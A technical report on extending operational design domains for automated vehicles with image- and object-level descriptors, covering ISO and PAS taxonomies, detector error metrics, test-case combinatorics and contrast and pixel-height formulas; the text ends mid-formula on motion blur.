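# Describing Automated-Driving Conditions by Image and Object Properties as well as Weather and Road Type

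## Operating domains, and how a vision system's errors are counted

An automated driving system is hardware and software that can perform the whole driving task for a sustained time. Its sensors and software have limits, so its developers write down the conditions they designed it for, including road types, weather, time of day and traffic. Engineers call these conditions the operational design domain, or ODD. They derive test scenarios from it, and regulators and insurers consult it to learn what a vehicle can do. A vehicle that is about to leave its ODD should hand control to a person or bring itself to a safe stop.

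Most operational design domains (ODDs) describe the driving situation as a whole. But a camera-based system works from images, and it succeeds or fails on each object separately. Researchers have therefore proposed adding measurable properties of the image to the ODD, such as brightness, contrast and blur, and properties of each object in it, such as its height in pixels, its distance and how much of it is hidden by something else.

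### The design domain and the wider domain

The usual definition of an operational design domain (ODD) comes from SAE International, the engineering association whose levels of driving automation the industry uses. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) quote the version adopted by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) in *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*. Under this definition, an ODD is the set of conditions in which a particular driving system, or one of its features, is specifically designed to work. It includes limits on environment, geography and time of day, and any traffic or road characteristics that must be present or absent.

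The operational domain is wider than the operational design domain (ODD), because it covers the conditions a vehicle can meet whether or not the system was designed for them. *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (ISO 34503, 2023) defines two parts of it. The target operational domain is the set of conditions in the place where the vehicle is meant to be deployed, and the current operational domain is the set of conditions around the vehicle at this moment. If a shuttle's ODD excludes snow but the shuttle serves a town where it snows, snow is in the target domain but outside the ODD, and the shuttle needs a safe way to respond when snow starts to fall.

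ISO's clause on how the domains relate is not quite consistent. It first describes the target domain as "often" a superset of the ODD, then a few lines later describes the ODD as "in general" a superset of the target domain. The first statement most likely describes what tends to happen, and the second what a town buying a shuttle service would want. ISO also concedes that no practical ODD definition will cover every attribute or occurrence in a target domain.

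Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, puts the relation in set notation. Take a list of attributes, each with the values it can have. The operational domain is the set of all combinations of those values, an ODD is a subset of it, and an ODD specification is a finite list of statements that marks out the subset. Shakeri's example has three attributes: road type, whether a pedestrian is on the road, and speed. That gives

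OD = {motorway, regional, rural} × {true, false} × ℝ

and a system for pedestrian-free motorways at less than 60 km/h has

ODD = {(motorway, false, v) : v < 60 km/h}.

The notation shows why "ODD taxonomy", the common name for documents like ISO 34503, is strictly a misnomer. An ODD is a property of one system and changes whenever the maker alters a sensor or a design decision. The standards committees have classified the attributes of the operational domain and their possible values, and this list stays the same when the maker fits a better camera. The looser usage persists. FAME's *Environmental condition* (2025), part of a glossary funded by the European Union, has "ODD attributes" as its parent term. ASAM (2025), an automotive standards association, is more careful and models the operational, target and current domains alongside the ODD in its exchange format, OpenODD.

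The list matters because a specification can only constrain the attributes on it. If the list has no entry for how much of a pedestrian is hidden, an ODD that admits pedestrians admits all of them, including those who are half hidden. Skoglund and colleagues distinguish a restrictive ODD, which contains only what its drafter names, from a permissive one, which contains everything its drafter does not exclude. Both have this gap, because every pedestrian is hidden to some degree (often zero), and neither kind of ODD can separate pedestrians by an attribute missing from its vocabulary.

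### The ISO 34503 tree

ISO 34503 mainly concerns level 3 systems, which drive but may prompt a person to take over, and level 4 systems, which can reach a safe stop without a person's help. A level 5 system would work everywhere, so its ODD would have no limits to describe. The standard arranges ODD attributes in a tree with three main branches.

Scenery elements are the parts of the surroundings that stay in place: zones, junctions, special structures and the drivable area, including its type, geometry, lanes, signs, edge and surface. A traffic light or a movable bridge counts as scenery even though its state changes. Environmental conditions are weather, particulates such as fog and dust, illumination and data connectivity. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the automated vehicle itself, which the standard calls the subject vehicle.

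Khastgir's *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (2020), written for the British Standards Institution (BSI) as PAS 1883, sets out a similar tree and gives a good idea of the attributes and their units. According to BSI's *PAS 1883:2025* (2025), the 2020 text informed the ISO standard, and the new edition is a guide to applying that standard. BSI withdrew the 2020 text on 25 March 2025, so the values below illustrate the approach and are not current requirements.

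| Branch | Attribute | Unit or classes in PAS 1883:2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Road type | motorway, radial, distributor, minor or slip road, parking, shared space |
| Scenery | Curves | radius of curvature |
| Environment | Wind | m/s, as an average and a 3-second gust |
| Environment | Rainfall | mm/h: light below 2.5; moderate 2.5–7.6; heavy 7.6–50; violent 50–100; cloudburst above 100 |
| Environment | Snowfall | visibility: light above 1 km; moderate 0.5–1 km; heavy below 0.5 km |
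| Environment | Illumination | lux: day above 2,000; night below 1; low ambient light in between |
| Dynamic | Traffic | density, volume, flow rate, types of road user, special vehicles |
| Dynamic | Subject vehicle | speed |

For rain, PAS 1883 requires drafters to use mm/h and to state the time interval and area over which they define the intensity. The intensity bands appear in a note and are optional, so drafters may choose others. The draft international standard, ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2022), uses the same 2.5 mm/h limit in an example of how detailed an ODD must be. If a system can handle only light rain, its ODD has to specify light rain rather than rain in general, because an entry higher in the hierarchy includes everything below it. Attributes may also depend on one another. In the draft's example, a vehicle has a top speed of 70 km/h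 in dry conditions and 40 km/h in rain.

Khastgir also reproduces a real ODD from a trial that the Capri project ran off public roads in Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park. The ODD allows shared space only, wind up to 15 m/s, rain up to 10 mm/h, light and moderate snow, and day and night. Among road users, it allows vulnerable road users (such as pedestrians and cyclists), animals and "non-motorized agents". It doesn't specify how visible any of them must be.

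Even the weather figures don't directly describe what a camera receives. Khastgir notes that rain varies within seconds and over tens of metres, so a vehicle can meet much heavier rain than the nearest gauge's average. The snow classes depend on how far a person can see, and Khastgir cautions that this measure applies directly only to sensors that work at visible wavelengths.

### One child, three levels of description

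A child in dark clothes might be 40 m ahead of an automated car at dusk on a dry urban street, with a parked car hiding the lower half of the child's body.

A scene-level descriptor is a property of the whole driving situation. In the vocabulary of PAS 1883, the scene is a minor road with a uniform surface, no rain, low ambient light, vulnerable road users present and the subject vehicle at, say, 40 km/h. This description is correct, but it would be equally correct if the pedestrian were an adult in a white coat, ten metres away and in plain view. The light band is also very wide, from 1 to 2,000 lux, so early dusk and near-darkness get the same label. Research datasets can be just as coarse. *Multi-label Scene Classification for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) has a time-of-day subset of 2,978 images, labelled Night, Daytime or Dawn/Dusk.

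An image-level descriptor is a single quantity that describes a whole camera image. Average brightness would distinguish early dusk from near-darkness, and a measure of blur would reveal a long exposure or a dirty lens. But a single number can be misleading about part of the image. For example, a bright strip of evening sky can raise the average brightness even when a child is standing in the darkest corner.

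An object-level descriptor is a quantity attached to one object. Only descriptors at this level capture the child's own situation: a distance of 40 m, an occlusion ratio (the hidden share of the object's area) of about one half, and low contrast between dark clothes and a dark background. Some datasets already have labels of this kind. For example, *CAR* (2021), a dataset of street images, labels the visible share of each vehicle in steps of 20%, which is one minus the occlusion ratio.

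Size in pixels is also an object-level descriptor, but it depends partly on the camera. If the child is 1.2 m tall and the camera has a focal length of 2,000 pixels, the whole body would span about 60 pixels of image height. With twice the focal length, it would span 120 in the same scene. Image brightness likewise depends on the exposure setting. Shakeri defines the operational domain by attributes of the physical surroundings, so descriptors that also depend on the sensor do not quite belong to it. Shakeri's scheme also gives each attribute one value at a given time and place, whereas a street with five pedestrians has five occlusion ratios. Adding the finer descriptors to an ODD therefore requires more than adding rows to the table.

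Current work on recognising ODD conditions from images tends to treat the two matters separately. In *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026) tested whether general-purpose models that handle both images and text could recognise 232 concepts, mostly signs, road markings and scenery, in 2,320 photographs. They built their list of concepts by extending the ISO tree. They left out pedestrians and vehicles, arguing that specialised detectors already handle these well and that moving objects are poorly suited to a test on still images. The list does include 42 "trigger conditions", such as reduced sign legibility, which is close to an object-level property. This leaves the people who test detectors to determine when detection of road users fails.

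### Counting a detector's errors

A detector is a learned model that locates and classifies objects in sensor data. For each object, it reports a class, a confidence score and a bounding box, which is a rectangle around the object, or a cuboid in three dimensions. To evaluate a detector, researchers need a second set of boxes, usually drawn or checked by human labellers, and a rule for deciding when two boxes refer to the same object.

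The usual rule is intersection over union, the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. Identical boxes score 1 and boxes that do not overlap score 0. The tester sets an overlap threshold, often 0.5, and drops all reports below some confidence cut-off. Starting with the most confident remaining report, the scoring program pairs each one with the labelled object of the same class that it overlaps most, provided the overlap reaches the threshold and that object is not already paired. Every unpaired object is a missed detection (a false negative). Every unpaired report is a false detection (a false positive), including a duplicate box on an object that already has one.

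Two ratios follow from these counts:

recall = correct detections / (correct detections + missed detections)

precision = correct detections / (correct detections + false detections)

Suppose a test set has 200 labelled pedestrians. The detector reports 180, and 160 of these each match a different labelled one. It has missed 40 people and made 20 false detections, so recall is 160/200, or 80%, and precision is 160/180, or about 89%. Lowering the confidence cut-off generally finds more of the 40 missed people but also produces more false detections. Recall therefore means little without the precision at the same cut-off.

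The threshold matters most for the objects this report is concerned with, such as a child whose lower half is hidden by a parked car. Suppose the labeller drew the box around the child's whole body, including the hidden part, making it 20 pixels wide and 60 high. A detector that boxes only the visible upper half covers 600 of the 1,200 square pixels and scores 0.5. This counts as a correct detection at a threshold of 0.5, but at 0.7 it counts as two errors, one missed detection and one false one, although the detector did respond to a real child.

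Small objects are at a similar disadvantage. If a correctly sized box is shifted 5 pixels sideways, the overlap falls to 0.6 for an object 20 pixels wide, but only to about 0.9 for a car 100 pixels wide. So part of any relation between an object's size and a detector's errors comes from the scoring rule. Some testers avoid box overlap for this or other reasons. Ünal and colleagues, for example, asked for the centre of each object in the part of their study that required locating objects, and measured how far off it was.

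All of these counts depend on the labels. In the collection of 2,320 photographs, Ünal and colleagues labelled each image only with its predominant concept. A model that correctly named something else in the image had no label to match, so they could report recall for that collection but not precision. Missing labels are a bigger problem with road users. If the labellers overlook a child whom the detector finds, the detection is counted as false, and if both overlook the child, no error is counted. The data include a missed object's distance, pixel height and occlusion ratio only if somebody has labelled it, and labellers probably overlook the same small, dark, half-hidden figures that detectors do.

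A vehicle on the road has no labels showing which objects are present. It can measure the brightness of every image it takes, but it can assign a height or distance only to objects it has detected, not to those it has missed. Object-level descriptors are therefore easier to use for analysing a test afterwards than for warning a vehicle in time.

Describing driving conditions in finer detail takes more labelling and ties the description to a particular camera. Whether this is worthwhile depends first on whether image-level and object-level descriptors predict a detector's errors better than scene labels do. It also depends on whether any standards body or regulator with authority over automated vehicles has adopted these descriptors.

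## Proposals for describing the image and the object

Lists of what makes an image hard to interpret existed before the ODD taxonomies described above. Two early lists, one from computer vision and one from vehicle safety, were used to check test data and plan validation. Later proposals include similar properties in the description of the operating domain itself.

### Two early checklists

*CV-HAZOP* (Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, 2015) applies the hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP), an established safety procedure from the chemical industry, to computer vision. In a HAZOP, engineers split a system into parts and list each part's parameters. They then pair every parameter with each of a fixed set of guide words, such as "no", "more", "less" and "part of", and ask what each pairing could mean and what harm could result.

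The group treated vision as a flow of information. Light leaves a source, passes through a medium such as air or fog, meets one or more objects and reaches the observer, a camera. An algorithm then interprets the camera's digital output. Information can be lost at any of these stages. The group split the observer into optics and electronics and put interactions between objects in a separate category, which made seven parts. The parts had 52 parameters in total, and combining each parameter with each of 17 guide words gave 884 pairings. Some pairings had several meanings and others had none, and the final list had 947 entries. According to Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger, the work involved nine experts over one year.

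Many entries lie below the scene level. At the image level, "less" applied to exposure time gives an image too dark for an algorithm to match its details. At the object level, "part of" gives an object partly covered by another, and "remote" gives an object so distant that it appears too small. The list therefore already included occlusion and apparent size, but it gave no numbers, such as how small is too small. The Japanese car industry's later taxonomy of perception disturbances also sorts problems by physical cause.

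Zendel and colleagues meant the list to measure how many of the relevant hazards a test dataset contains. A tester strikes out the entries that don't apply to the task, looks for the rest in the images and reports the share found. They tried this on stereo vision, which estimates distance by comparing two camera images. Six experts kept 289 entries as relevant, dropped 552 as inapplicable and could not judge the other 106 from the images. They found 76 of the 289, or about a quarter, in KITTI, a well-known set of road scenes, and 34 and 57 in two sets of indoor scenes. Most of the hazards they found involved over- or underexposure, too little texture, or occlusion.

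They also tested six stereo algorithms, which made between 1.05 and 2.23 times as many errors in the areas marked as hazardous as in the images as a whole. Boxes of the same size in random positions had roughly the average error rate, so the small size of the areas doesn't explain the difference. This is decent evidence that experts with a checklist can spot difficult parts of an image, although it concerns distance estimation and not the detection of road users. The KITTI results are the least reliable. Their reference distances came from a laser scanner (lidar), which supplied values for only 37% of the marked pixels because reflective, transparent and very dark surfaces are difficult for the scanner to measure too. *Joint Camera and LiDAR Risk Analysis* (Zendel et al., 2023) later extended the hazard analysis to lidar and again found that many camera hazards coincide with poor lidar data.

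In *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?*, Koopman and Fratrik (2019) drew on their experience with several autonomous-vehicle projects to list what a developer has to validate for the whole vehicle. They arranged the factors along four axes, which separate objects from the ODD: the ODD itself, object and event detection and response, vehicle manoeuvres, and fault management.

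Their ODD axis includes a few conditions that affect the image directly, such as glare, clutter and the minimum illumination that cameras need. The object axis mostly lists kinds of objects: children, draft animals, funeral processions, downed power lines. It also includes things that can trigger false detections, such as a bouncing drink can or a steel bridge joint. Dirt, scratches and smashed insects on a sensor come under faults. The list has no entry for how large an object appears in the image or how much of it is visible.

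The public master list was meant to keep developers from overlooking problems that others already knew about. Koopman and Fratrik also require developers to consider every combination of factors across the four axes, and either exclude it from the intended operation or ensure that the system handles it. They warn against dismissing combinations as unlikely, because in a large fleet unlikely events happen to some vehicle quite often.

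### From the city to the print on a jacket

The most explicit attempt to extend an ODD downwards comes from the FZI research centre in Karlsruhe. Padusinski, Steinhauser and colleagues (2024), in *The Machine Vision Iceberg Explained*, criticise the six-layer model, a common scheme that sorts the contents of a traffic situation into layers such as the road network, roadside structures, moving objects and environmental conditions. In their view it covers the breadth of an ODD but omits the attributes of objects and the relations between an object and its surroundings. They add seven "granularity orders", which run from the whole domain (+3) down to surface features (−3). The child at dusk from the previous section could have this description:

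| Order | Name | What it records | The child |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | Domain | type of region | city |
| +2 | Scene | the setting that the visible objects make up | residential street with parked cars |
| +1 | Object group | a class of similar objects | people |
| 0 | Object instance | the single object | pedestrian |
| −1 | Object module | the side that faces the camera | side view |
| −2 | Object component | characteristic visible parts | head, shoulders, one arm |
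| −3 | Object elements | patterns, lettering, curvature, reflections | dark fabric with a printed number |

The orders come from a list of seven types of recognition failure that Padusinski and colleagues adapted from human perceptual disorders. A detector may recognise people in front of buildings but miss them in front of a park, which is a failure in the relation between an object (order 0) and a scene (order +2). It may also detect one arm sticking out but not infer a person (order −2), or mistake a print on a T-shirt for a traffic sign (order −3).

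The tester treats the detector as a black box. For each object, they write out the chain from domain to surface feature and mark the result as recognised, misclassified, unrecognised or "phantom" (a false detection). When failures recur, a link that the failed chains share is a possible cause.

One of their trials shows why this can help. A test of whether a system recognised a person crossing the road failed repeatedly because the detector mistook a 30 km/h marking painted on the road for a car, and the vehicle stopped. A scenario-level record would have shown only a failed pedestrian test. In another trial, software that labels image regions classified a stop-sign logo on a T-shirt as a real traffic sign.

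But these are a handful of failures from three scenarios, which the researchers analyzed by hand. They show that the orders can describe a failure after it happens, but not whether the orders can predict one. The scheme also has gaps for this report's purposes. Its definitions have no obvious place for the brightness or blur of the whole image. It represents the child's hidden legs only as missing components at order −2, without an occlusion ratio, and it omits distance and pixel height. A list of 21 factors from Volkswagen is closer to measurement because it includes formulas for computing its quantities.

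Padusinski and colleagues acknowledge that the number of factors remains a major challenge and that nobody can label terabytes of recordings this way by hand. Automatic labelling would have to be very reliable because the results are meant to support claims about high-risk systems.

### Extensions published in 2026

Work from 2026 mostly makes ODD descriptions longer or more formal, and reaches the object only in part.

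The May 2026 study by Ünal and colleagues, a Volkswagen-led group, belongs to the first kind. Their extended ISO list has no entries for pixel height, distance or occlusion ratio. It also omits moving road users, so it goes below the scene level only for fixed objects, such as signs that are hard to read.

Ünal and colleagues tested whether general-purpose models could act as an "ODD sensor" without special training. With a plain list of labels, GPT-4o found the right concept in 40% of the images. Splitting the task among five specialised prompts, each with its own reasoning steps, raised this to 73%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did equally well with the same method. They consider that too low for a vehicle to rely on alone, since an undetected condition could let the system engage where it shouldn't, but they think the method could be useful offline, such as for auditing a route in advance. The models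 date from 2024 and 2025, so the figure probably understates what the method could achieve now.

Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, attaches probabilities to an ontology, a formal list of the things in a domain with their attributes and relations. Wiesbrock does this because a learned system's score depends on the mix of cases in the test. Suppose a classifier recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its accuracy is 94% on a test set of 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86% on a set of 100 cats and 900 dogs. Similarly, if a detector found 95% of pedestrians in full view and 60% of those half hidden, its recall would be 91.5% on a test set where 10% of pedestrians are half hidden, and 81% on a set where 40% are.

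In Wiesbrock's method, the drafter states how often each value occurs on its own and describes the dependencies in simple terms, for example that it doesn't snow when it is warm, or that high-speed railway lines have gentler curves than urban ones. An algorithm then computes a joint distribution that respects both, because specifying the probability of every combination directly would be infeasible. The worked example is an automatic train. It includes signals with a type, a state and a position relative to the track, as well as cars with a speed and a colour. These attributes are below the scene level, and a drafter could add occlusion to them, but the model has no image-level quantities.

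In *Towards Safer Cities*, Kroth, Martinez and Peters (2026) use the six-layer model to plan recordings for training data, with trucks and trams as case studies. They compare the target ODD with existing datasets, then search a map for places that would fill the gaps, such as cobbled streets or tram crossings. They describe conditions only at the level of scenes and object classes.

### Why an operator cannot exclude half-hidden pedestrians

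The main conceptual objection to object-level descriptors concerns the purpose of an ODD. In *Towards an Operational Design Domain That Supports the Safety Argumentation*, Gyllenhammar, Johansson and colleagues (2020) describe the ODD as restricting where the system is valid, and the safety case as complete only if something ensures that the vehicle will not leave the ODD. Ünal and colleagues agree, and add that a system outside its ODD should not engage.

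Fog fits this scheme because an operator can read the forecast and keep the shuttle in the depot. But an operator serving a street with parked cars cannot avoid half-hidden pedestrians. They appear without warning, the situation may last only a second, and the vehicle cannot count the people it has failed to detect. Pixel height is even less suitable as an ODD condition. The child from the earlier example spans 60 pixels at 40 m but would span only 24 at 100 m. If the ODD required every pedestrian to be at least 60 pixels tall, the vehicle would leave the ODD whenever a child of that height came into view more than 40 m away. Kroth and colleagues had a milder form of this problem when planning their recordings. They could choose the roads and, roughly, the weather, but could not anticipate which moving objects would be present.

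This argument against using object properties as entry conditions seems right. It is much weaker against image-level descriptors, because a dark image or a dirty lens usually persists for a while and the vehicle can measure the effects in every frame. A maker could reasonably set a minimum brightness or a maximum blur. An operator can also make half-hidden pedestrians rarer by avoiding streets with kerbside parking, although that is a scene-level restriction.

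Object properties still matter despite this objection. Under Koopman and Fratrik's rule, a developer has to either exclude a combination or handle it. Nobody can exclude half-hidden pedestrians from an ordinary street, so the system has to handle them, and someone has to specify how well. Object-level descriptors can be used to write these performance requirements. For example, a specification might require 95% recall, at a stated precision, for pedestrians who are at least 60 pixels tall and no more than half hidden. Work on learned components in aviation similarly separates the component's operating domain from that of the whole system.

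Wiesbrock intends the probabilistic model partly as a requirements document of this kind, in which customer and developer agree on the environment and attach quality targets to it. Wiesbrock sets the target for each group of people separately, because a system that must miss no more than about one person in 100 million could meet that target on average while missing people with dark skin 200 times as often as people with light skin. The same reasoning applies to people partly hidden by a parked car.

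The descriptors can also serve as a checklist for training and test data, the purpose of most of these proposals. Their third use is in a run-time monitor, a program that checks for conditions in which the detector is unreliable. False alarms matter here too, because an unnecessary fallback in dense traffic is itself a hazard, as Ünal and colleagues point out. Brightness and blur suit a monitor better than object-level descriptors, because the vehicle has no such descriptors for an object it fails to detect.

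| Proposal | Reach below the scene level | Intended use |
|---|---|---|
| Zendel and colleagues | image and object, without numbers | measuring how many hazards a test dataset covers |
| Koopman and Fratrik | a few image conditions; kinds of object | checklist for validating a vehicle |
| Padusinski and colleagues | object parts and surfaces | explaining failures in black-box tests |
| Ünal and colleagues | fixed objects only | monitoring the ODD; for now, offline audits |
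| Wiesbrock | some object attributes, including position | requirements, choice of test cases, check of training data |
| Kroth and colleagues | none | planning recordings |

### How quickly the combinations multiply

An opposing concern is that these lists are already too long. Each new descriptor multiplies the number of situations that a tester might have to cover. Take six descriptors, say brightness, contrast, blur, distance, pixel height and occlusion ratio, and divide each into four bands. That gives

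4⁶ = 4,096 combinations

for a single object. PAS 1883's three bands of illumination and six of rainfall (counting no rain as one) make 18 scene descriptions, which brings the total to 73,728. If two objects in the same image can affect each other's detection, their distances, heights and occlusion ratios multiply as well.

The cost becomes clear when a tester wants a reliable error rate for each combination. Wiesbrock gives a standard formula for the number of test cases,

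n ≥ (z/d)² · p

where p is the failure rate, d the acceptable margin of error and z a constant that depends on the confidence level (1.96 for 95%). If a detector misses 5% of objects and the tester wants to know this to within one percentage point, n is 1,921. For all 4,096 combinations, that comes to about 7.9 million labelled objects, many of them in situations that almost never occur.

The true number is smaller because the descriptors are not independent. With a given camera, an adult's distance largely determines their height in pixels. If distance determined height completely, one of the six descriptors would be redundant and 1,024 combinations would remain, which would still require nearly two million objects.

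Software testers often deal with such numbers by combinatorial selection, choosing a small set of tests in which every pair of values occurs at least once. For six descriptors with four bands each, a few dozen tests are enough. Wiesbrock objects that such a set ignores how often each case occurs and therefore gives no valid estimate of performance in the real environment. Koopman and Fratrik warn that some combinations may be dangerous even though the developer has dealt with each factor separately. A set that covers all pairs can miss a failure that requires three conditions at once, for example when a small, half-hidden child appears in a dark image.

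Sampling cases in proportion to their frequency gives a sound overall estimate but leaves few examples of rare combinations. A situation that accounts for one object in 10,000 would probably not appear among 1,921 random cases. For especially important situations, a tester can draw a separate sample from within the group, as Wiesbrock does for the targets by skin colour.

None of this determines how long the list should be. Fraunhofer IESE's *ODD Change Management* (2025), a project description from a German software-engineering institute, reports that no guidance exists for choosing the right level of detail in an ODD. The University of York's *Defining the operating environment*, part of its safety guidance, gives a very detailed scheme for weather but cautions developers to consider carefully whether they need that much detail.

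Wiesbrock's "uniformity hypothesis" is the most useful criterion among these proposals. Under it, the drafter keeps dividing a class until the failure rate is likely to be the same throughout. If a detector misses half-hidden pedestrians more often than visible ones, "pedestrian" is too coarse and the description should include occlusion. If contrast makes no difference once brightness is known, the drafter can leave it out. Wiesbrock concedes that hardly anyone has the resources to do this systematically and recommends modelling as finely as is practical. That advice doesn't specify when to stop, but the criterion does make the length of the list an empirical question, which a tester can settle only by measuring the descriptors for each object and comparing them with the detector's errors.

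## How the descriptors are measured

Comparing a descriptor with a detector's errors requires a number for every image or object. Most of the formulas come from Volkswagen's list of 21 factors, presented in *Performance Limiting Factors of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Bayzidi, Smajic and colleagues, 2022). *Safety Analysis of Deep Learning based 2D Pedestrian Detectors* (2022), a master's thesis by co-author Smajić, explains the calculations in more detail. The two texts define several factors differently under the same name, so their values are not always comparable.

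### Brightness, edges and entropy

The pixel-based formulas start from a greyscale image, in which each pixel has a value between 0 (black) and 255 (white). Brightness is the average:

brightness = mean grey value / 255

Average brightness can be computed from the image alone, but it depends on both the light in the street and the camera's settings. As dusk falls, automatic exposure keeps the shutter open longer and amplifies the signal, which keeps the average fairly steady. A dusk image can therefore be about as bright as a midday one, with the loss of light showing up as noise and motion blur. A monitor that relies on brightness should also record the exposure time and the amplification.

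Bayzidi and colleagues measure a single pedestrian's brightness by averaging over the whole bounding box, while Smajić averages over the pedestrian's own pixels only. If a pedestrian with a grey value of 40 fills half the box and the wall behind has a value of 200, the first method gives a brightness of 0.47 and the second gives 0.16, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Edge strength measures how sharply grey values change from pixel to pixel. The usual tool is the Sobel filter. For the horizontal change dx at a pixel, it subtracts the three neighbours on the left from the three on the right, counting the middle ones double. The vertical change dy works the same way. Then

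M = √(dx² + dy²)

edge strength = mean of M over all pixels / 255

Smajić gives M a range of 0 to 255, but a clean vertical edge between grey values of 40 and 200 produces M = 4 × 160 = 640. M stays within the stated range only if the software clips or rescales it, and two teams that do this differently will get different values from the same image. A low value can also come from either a blurred image or an empty street, because both have few sharp edges.

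Boundary edge strength is the same average taken only along the pedestrian's outline. It is low when someone in a black jacket stands in front of a dark building. To locate the outline, software starts with a mask that marks every pixel belonging to the pedestrian. It makes one slightly enlarged copy of the mask and one slightly shrunken copy, then subtracts the second from the first, which leaves a band a pixel or two wide. A hand-drawn mask can easily be off by that much, and the band then misses the true outline. Background edge strength averages M over the rest of the bounding box, to find cases where a busy background might distract the detector.

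Entropy describes how varied the grey values in the bounding box are:

H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

where pₖ is the share of pixels with grey value k. A uniform box scores 0, and the maximum is 8 bits. The formula ignores where the pixels are, so shuffling them all would leave the entropy unchanged, and sensor noise raises it without adding any useful detail. Size matters too. A box of N pixels cannot exceed log₂ N bits, which is 5.3 for a distant figure of 4 by 10 pixels. Part of any relation between entropy and missed detections may therefore be a relation with size.

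### Six values for the contrast of one figure

Bayzidi and colleagues define contrast as

contrast = σ / 128

where σ is the standard deviation of the grey values. The largest possible σ is 127.5, for an image that is half black and half white, so the result stays just below 1. Smajić divides by 73.9 instead and calls that the maximum. It is actually the standard deviation of an image in which every grey value occurs equally often, and the half-black, half-white image scores 1.73 on this scale. The two also differ on the area. Bayzidi and colleagues introduce the measure as the contrast of the image, but their formula uses only the pixels in the object's bounding box. Smajić uses the whole image.

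Both texts measure the contrast between a pedestrian and the background by computing the contrast within each area and taking the absolute difference. This compares how much brightness varies within each area, not how bright the areas are. A uniformly dark pedestrian (brightness 40) against a uniformly bright wall (brightness 200) therefore scores zero, although the pedestrian would be easy to see.

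Older optical measures compare the two levels directly. Michelson contrast divides their difference by their sum, which gives 160/240, or 0.67. Weber contrast divides the difference by a reference level, but sources disagree about which one. Klein, Eleftheriou and colleagues (2023), of the camera-testing company DXOMARK, use the background in *Evaluation of image quality metrics designed for DRI tasks with automotive cameras*. The test-software maker Imatest uses the darker level in *Contrast Detection Probability*, part of its product documentation.

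| Measure | Dark figure (40) filling half the box, bright wall (200) |
|---|---|
| Contrast to background, Bayzidi and colleagues | 0 |
| σ / 128 over the box | 0.63 |
| σ / 73.9 over the box | 1.08 |
| Michelson | 0.67 |
| Weber, divided by the background | 0.80 |
| Weber, divided by the darker level | 4.00 |

The opposite failure is also possible. A boldly patterned jacket with a standard deviation of 60, in front of a flat wall of the same average grey, scores 0.47 on the contrast-to-background measure but zero on Michelson contrast of the averages.

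Michelson and Weber contrast are meant for the light in the scene, and grey values are usually not proportional to that light. If the camera uses a typical display encoding (a gamma of 2.2), grey values of 40 and 200 give a Michelson contrast of 0.67, but the contrast in the scene is about 0.94. A requirement of "a contrast of at least 0.5" is therefore meaningless without the formula, the area and the encoding.

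### Measuring contrast for machines

Camera engineers have the related problem of testing whether a camera preserves enough contrast for software to work with. P2020, a working group of the engineering association IEEE, took this up for cars. *Contrast detection probability* (Artmann, Geese and Gäde, 2019) describes the measure in its title as the most important indicator the group was working on.

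The tester photographs a chart with two uniform grey patches whose true contrast is known. Because of noise, pixels from the same patch do not all have the same value. The tester therefore computes a separate contrast for many pairs of pixels, one from each patch, and counts how many come out close to the truth:

CDP = Pr[ C·(1 − δ) ≤ measured contrast ≤ C·(1 + δ) ]

where C is the true contrast and δ the tolerance. Klein and colleagues used a Michelson contrast of 6% and a tolerance of 10%, so a pair counted if its contrast was between 5.4% and 6.6%. Imatest lets the user set the limits freely. Removing the upper limit means that a camera that exaggerates contrast also passes.

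A simpler alternative is the contrast signal-to-noise ratio, the mean of the measured contrasts divided by their standard deviation. If the measurements follow a normal distribution around the true value, a ratio of 10 corresponds to a contrast detection probability (CDP) of 68% at a 10% tolerance, and a ratio of 20 to 95%. Unlike the CDP, the ratio needs no tolerance and doesn't level off at 100%. But when one patch is completely black and the other completely white, the standard deviation is zero and the ratio is undefined, even though the patches are very easy to tell apart.

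Klein and colleagues tested whether these measures predict how well a neural network reads licence plates. They simulated an 8-bit camera and generated about 7,000 plate images, with 30 plates at each of 230 combinations of brightness and contrast. For characters with strokes 4 or 8 pixels wide, the correlation between CDP and the share of plates read correctly was above 0.8 at every noise level. It was lower for 2-pixel strokes in noisy images, as expected, because CDP is measured on uniform patches, which contain no detail, and therefore ignores blur and resolution. To cover these, they also used a chart of increasingly fine patterns and found the finest scale that the camera still reproduced well enough. That limit tracked the smallest readable plates fairly well as they varied blur and noise.

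The test was entirely simulated, and reading a plate at a known position is easier to define than finding a child in a street. CDP also describes a camera rather than a street image, because it requires the true contrast. A vehicle cannot compute it while driving, but a developer can use it to find the light levels at which a camera still reproduces a contrast of, say, 6%. IEEE (2025) has since published the finished standard. *IEEE-2020 Standard Testing*, a summary by the test-equipment maker Image Engineering, lists the contrast signal-to-noise ratio among the standard's metrics.

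### Height in pixels and motion blur

For an upright object near the middle of the image, and a lens with little distortion,

height in pixels = f · H / Z

where f is the focal length in pixels, H the real height and Z the distance. With a focal length of 1,250 pixels, an adult of 1.7 m at 40 m spans about 53 pixels and a child of 1.1 m about 34. An adult at 62 m would also span 34 pixels, so pixel height alone cannot distinguish a near child from a distant adult.

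An object's size in pixels should be measured in the image that the detector receives. One of the six networks that Bayzidi and colleagues tested shrinks every image to 300 by 300 pixels. If the original were 1,200 pixels high, the adult at 40 m would be only 13 pixels tall after shrinking, and the child less than 9. Any requirement in pixels should therefore state the resolution at the detector's input.

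Motion blur isn't among the 21 factors, but the same geometry gives an estimate. During an exposure of t seconds, a pedestrian crossing at speed v moves v · t metres. In the image this is

blur from walking = f · v · t / Z

At 1.4 m/s, 40 m and an exposure of 10 milliseconds, the blur is 0.44 pixels, which is negligible. If the camera itself turns at ω radians per second, the image near its centre shifts by

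blur from turning ≈ f · ω · t

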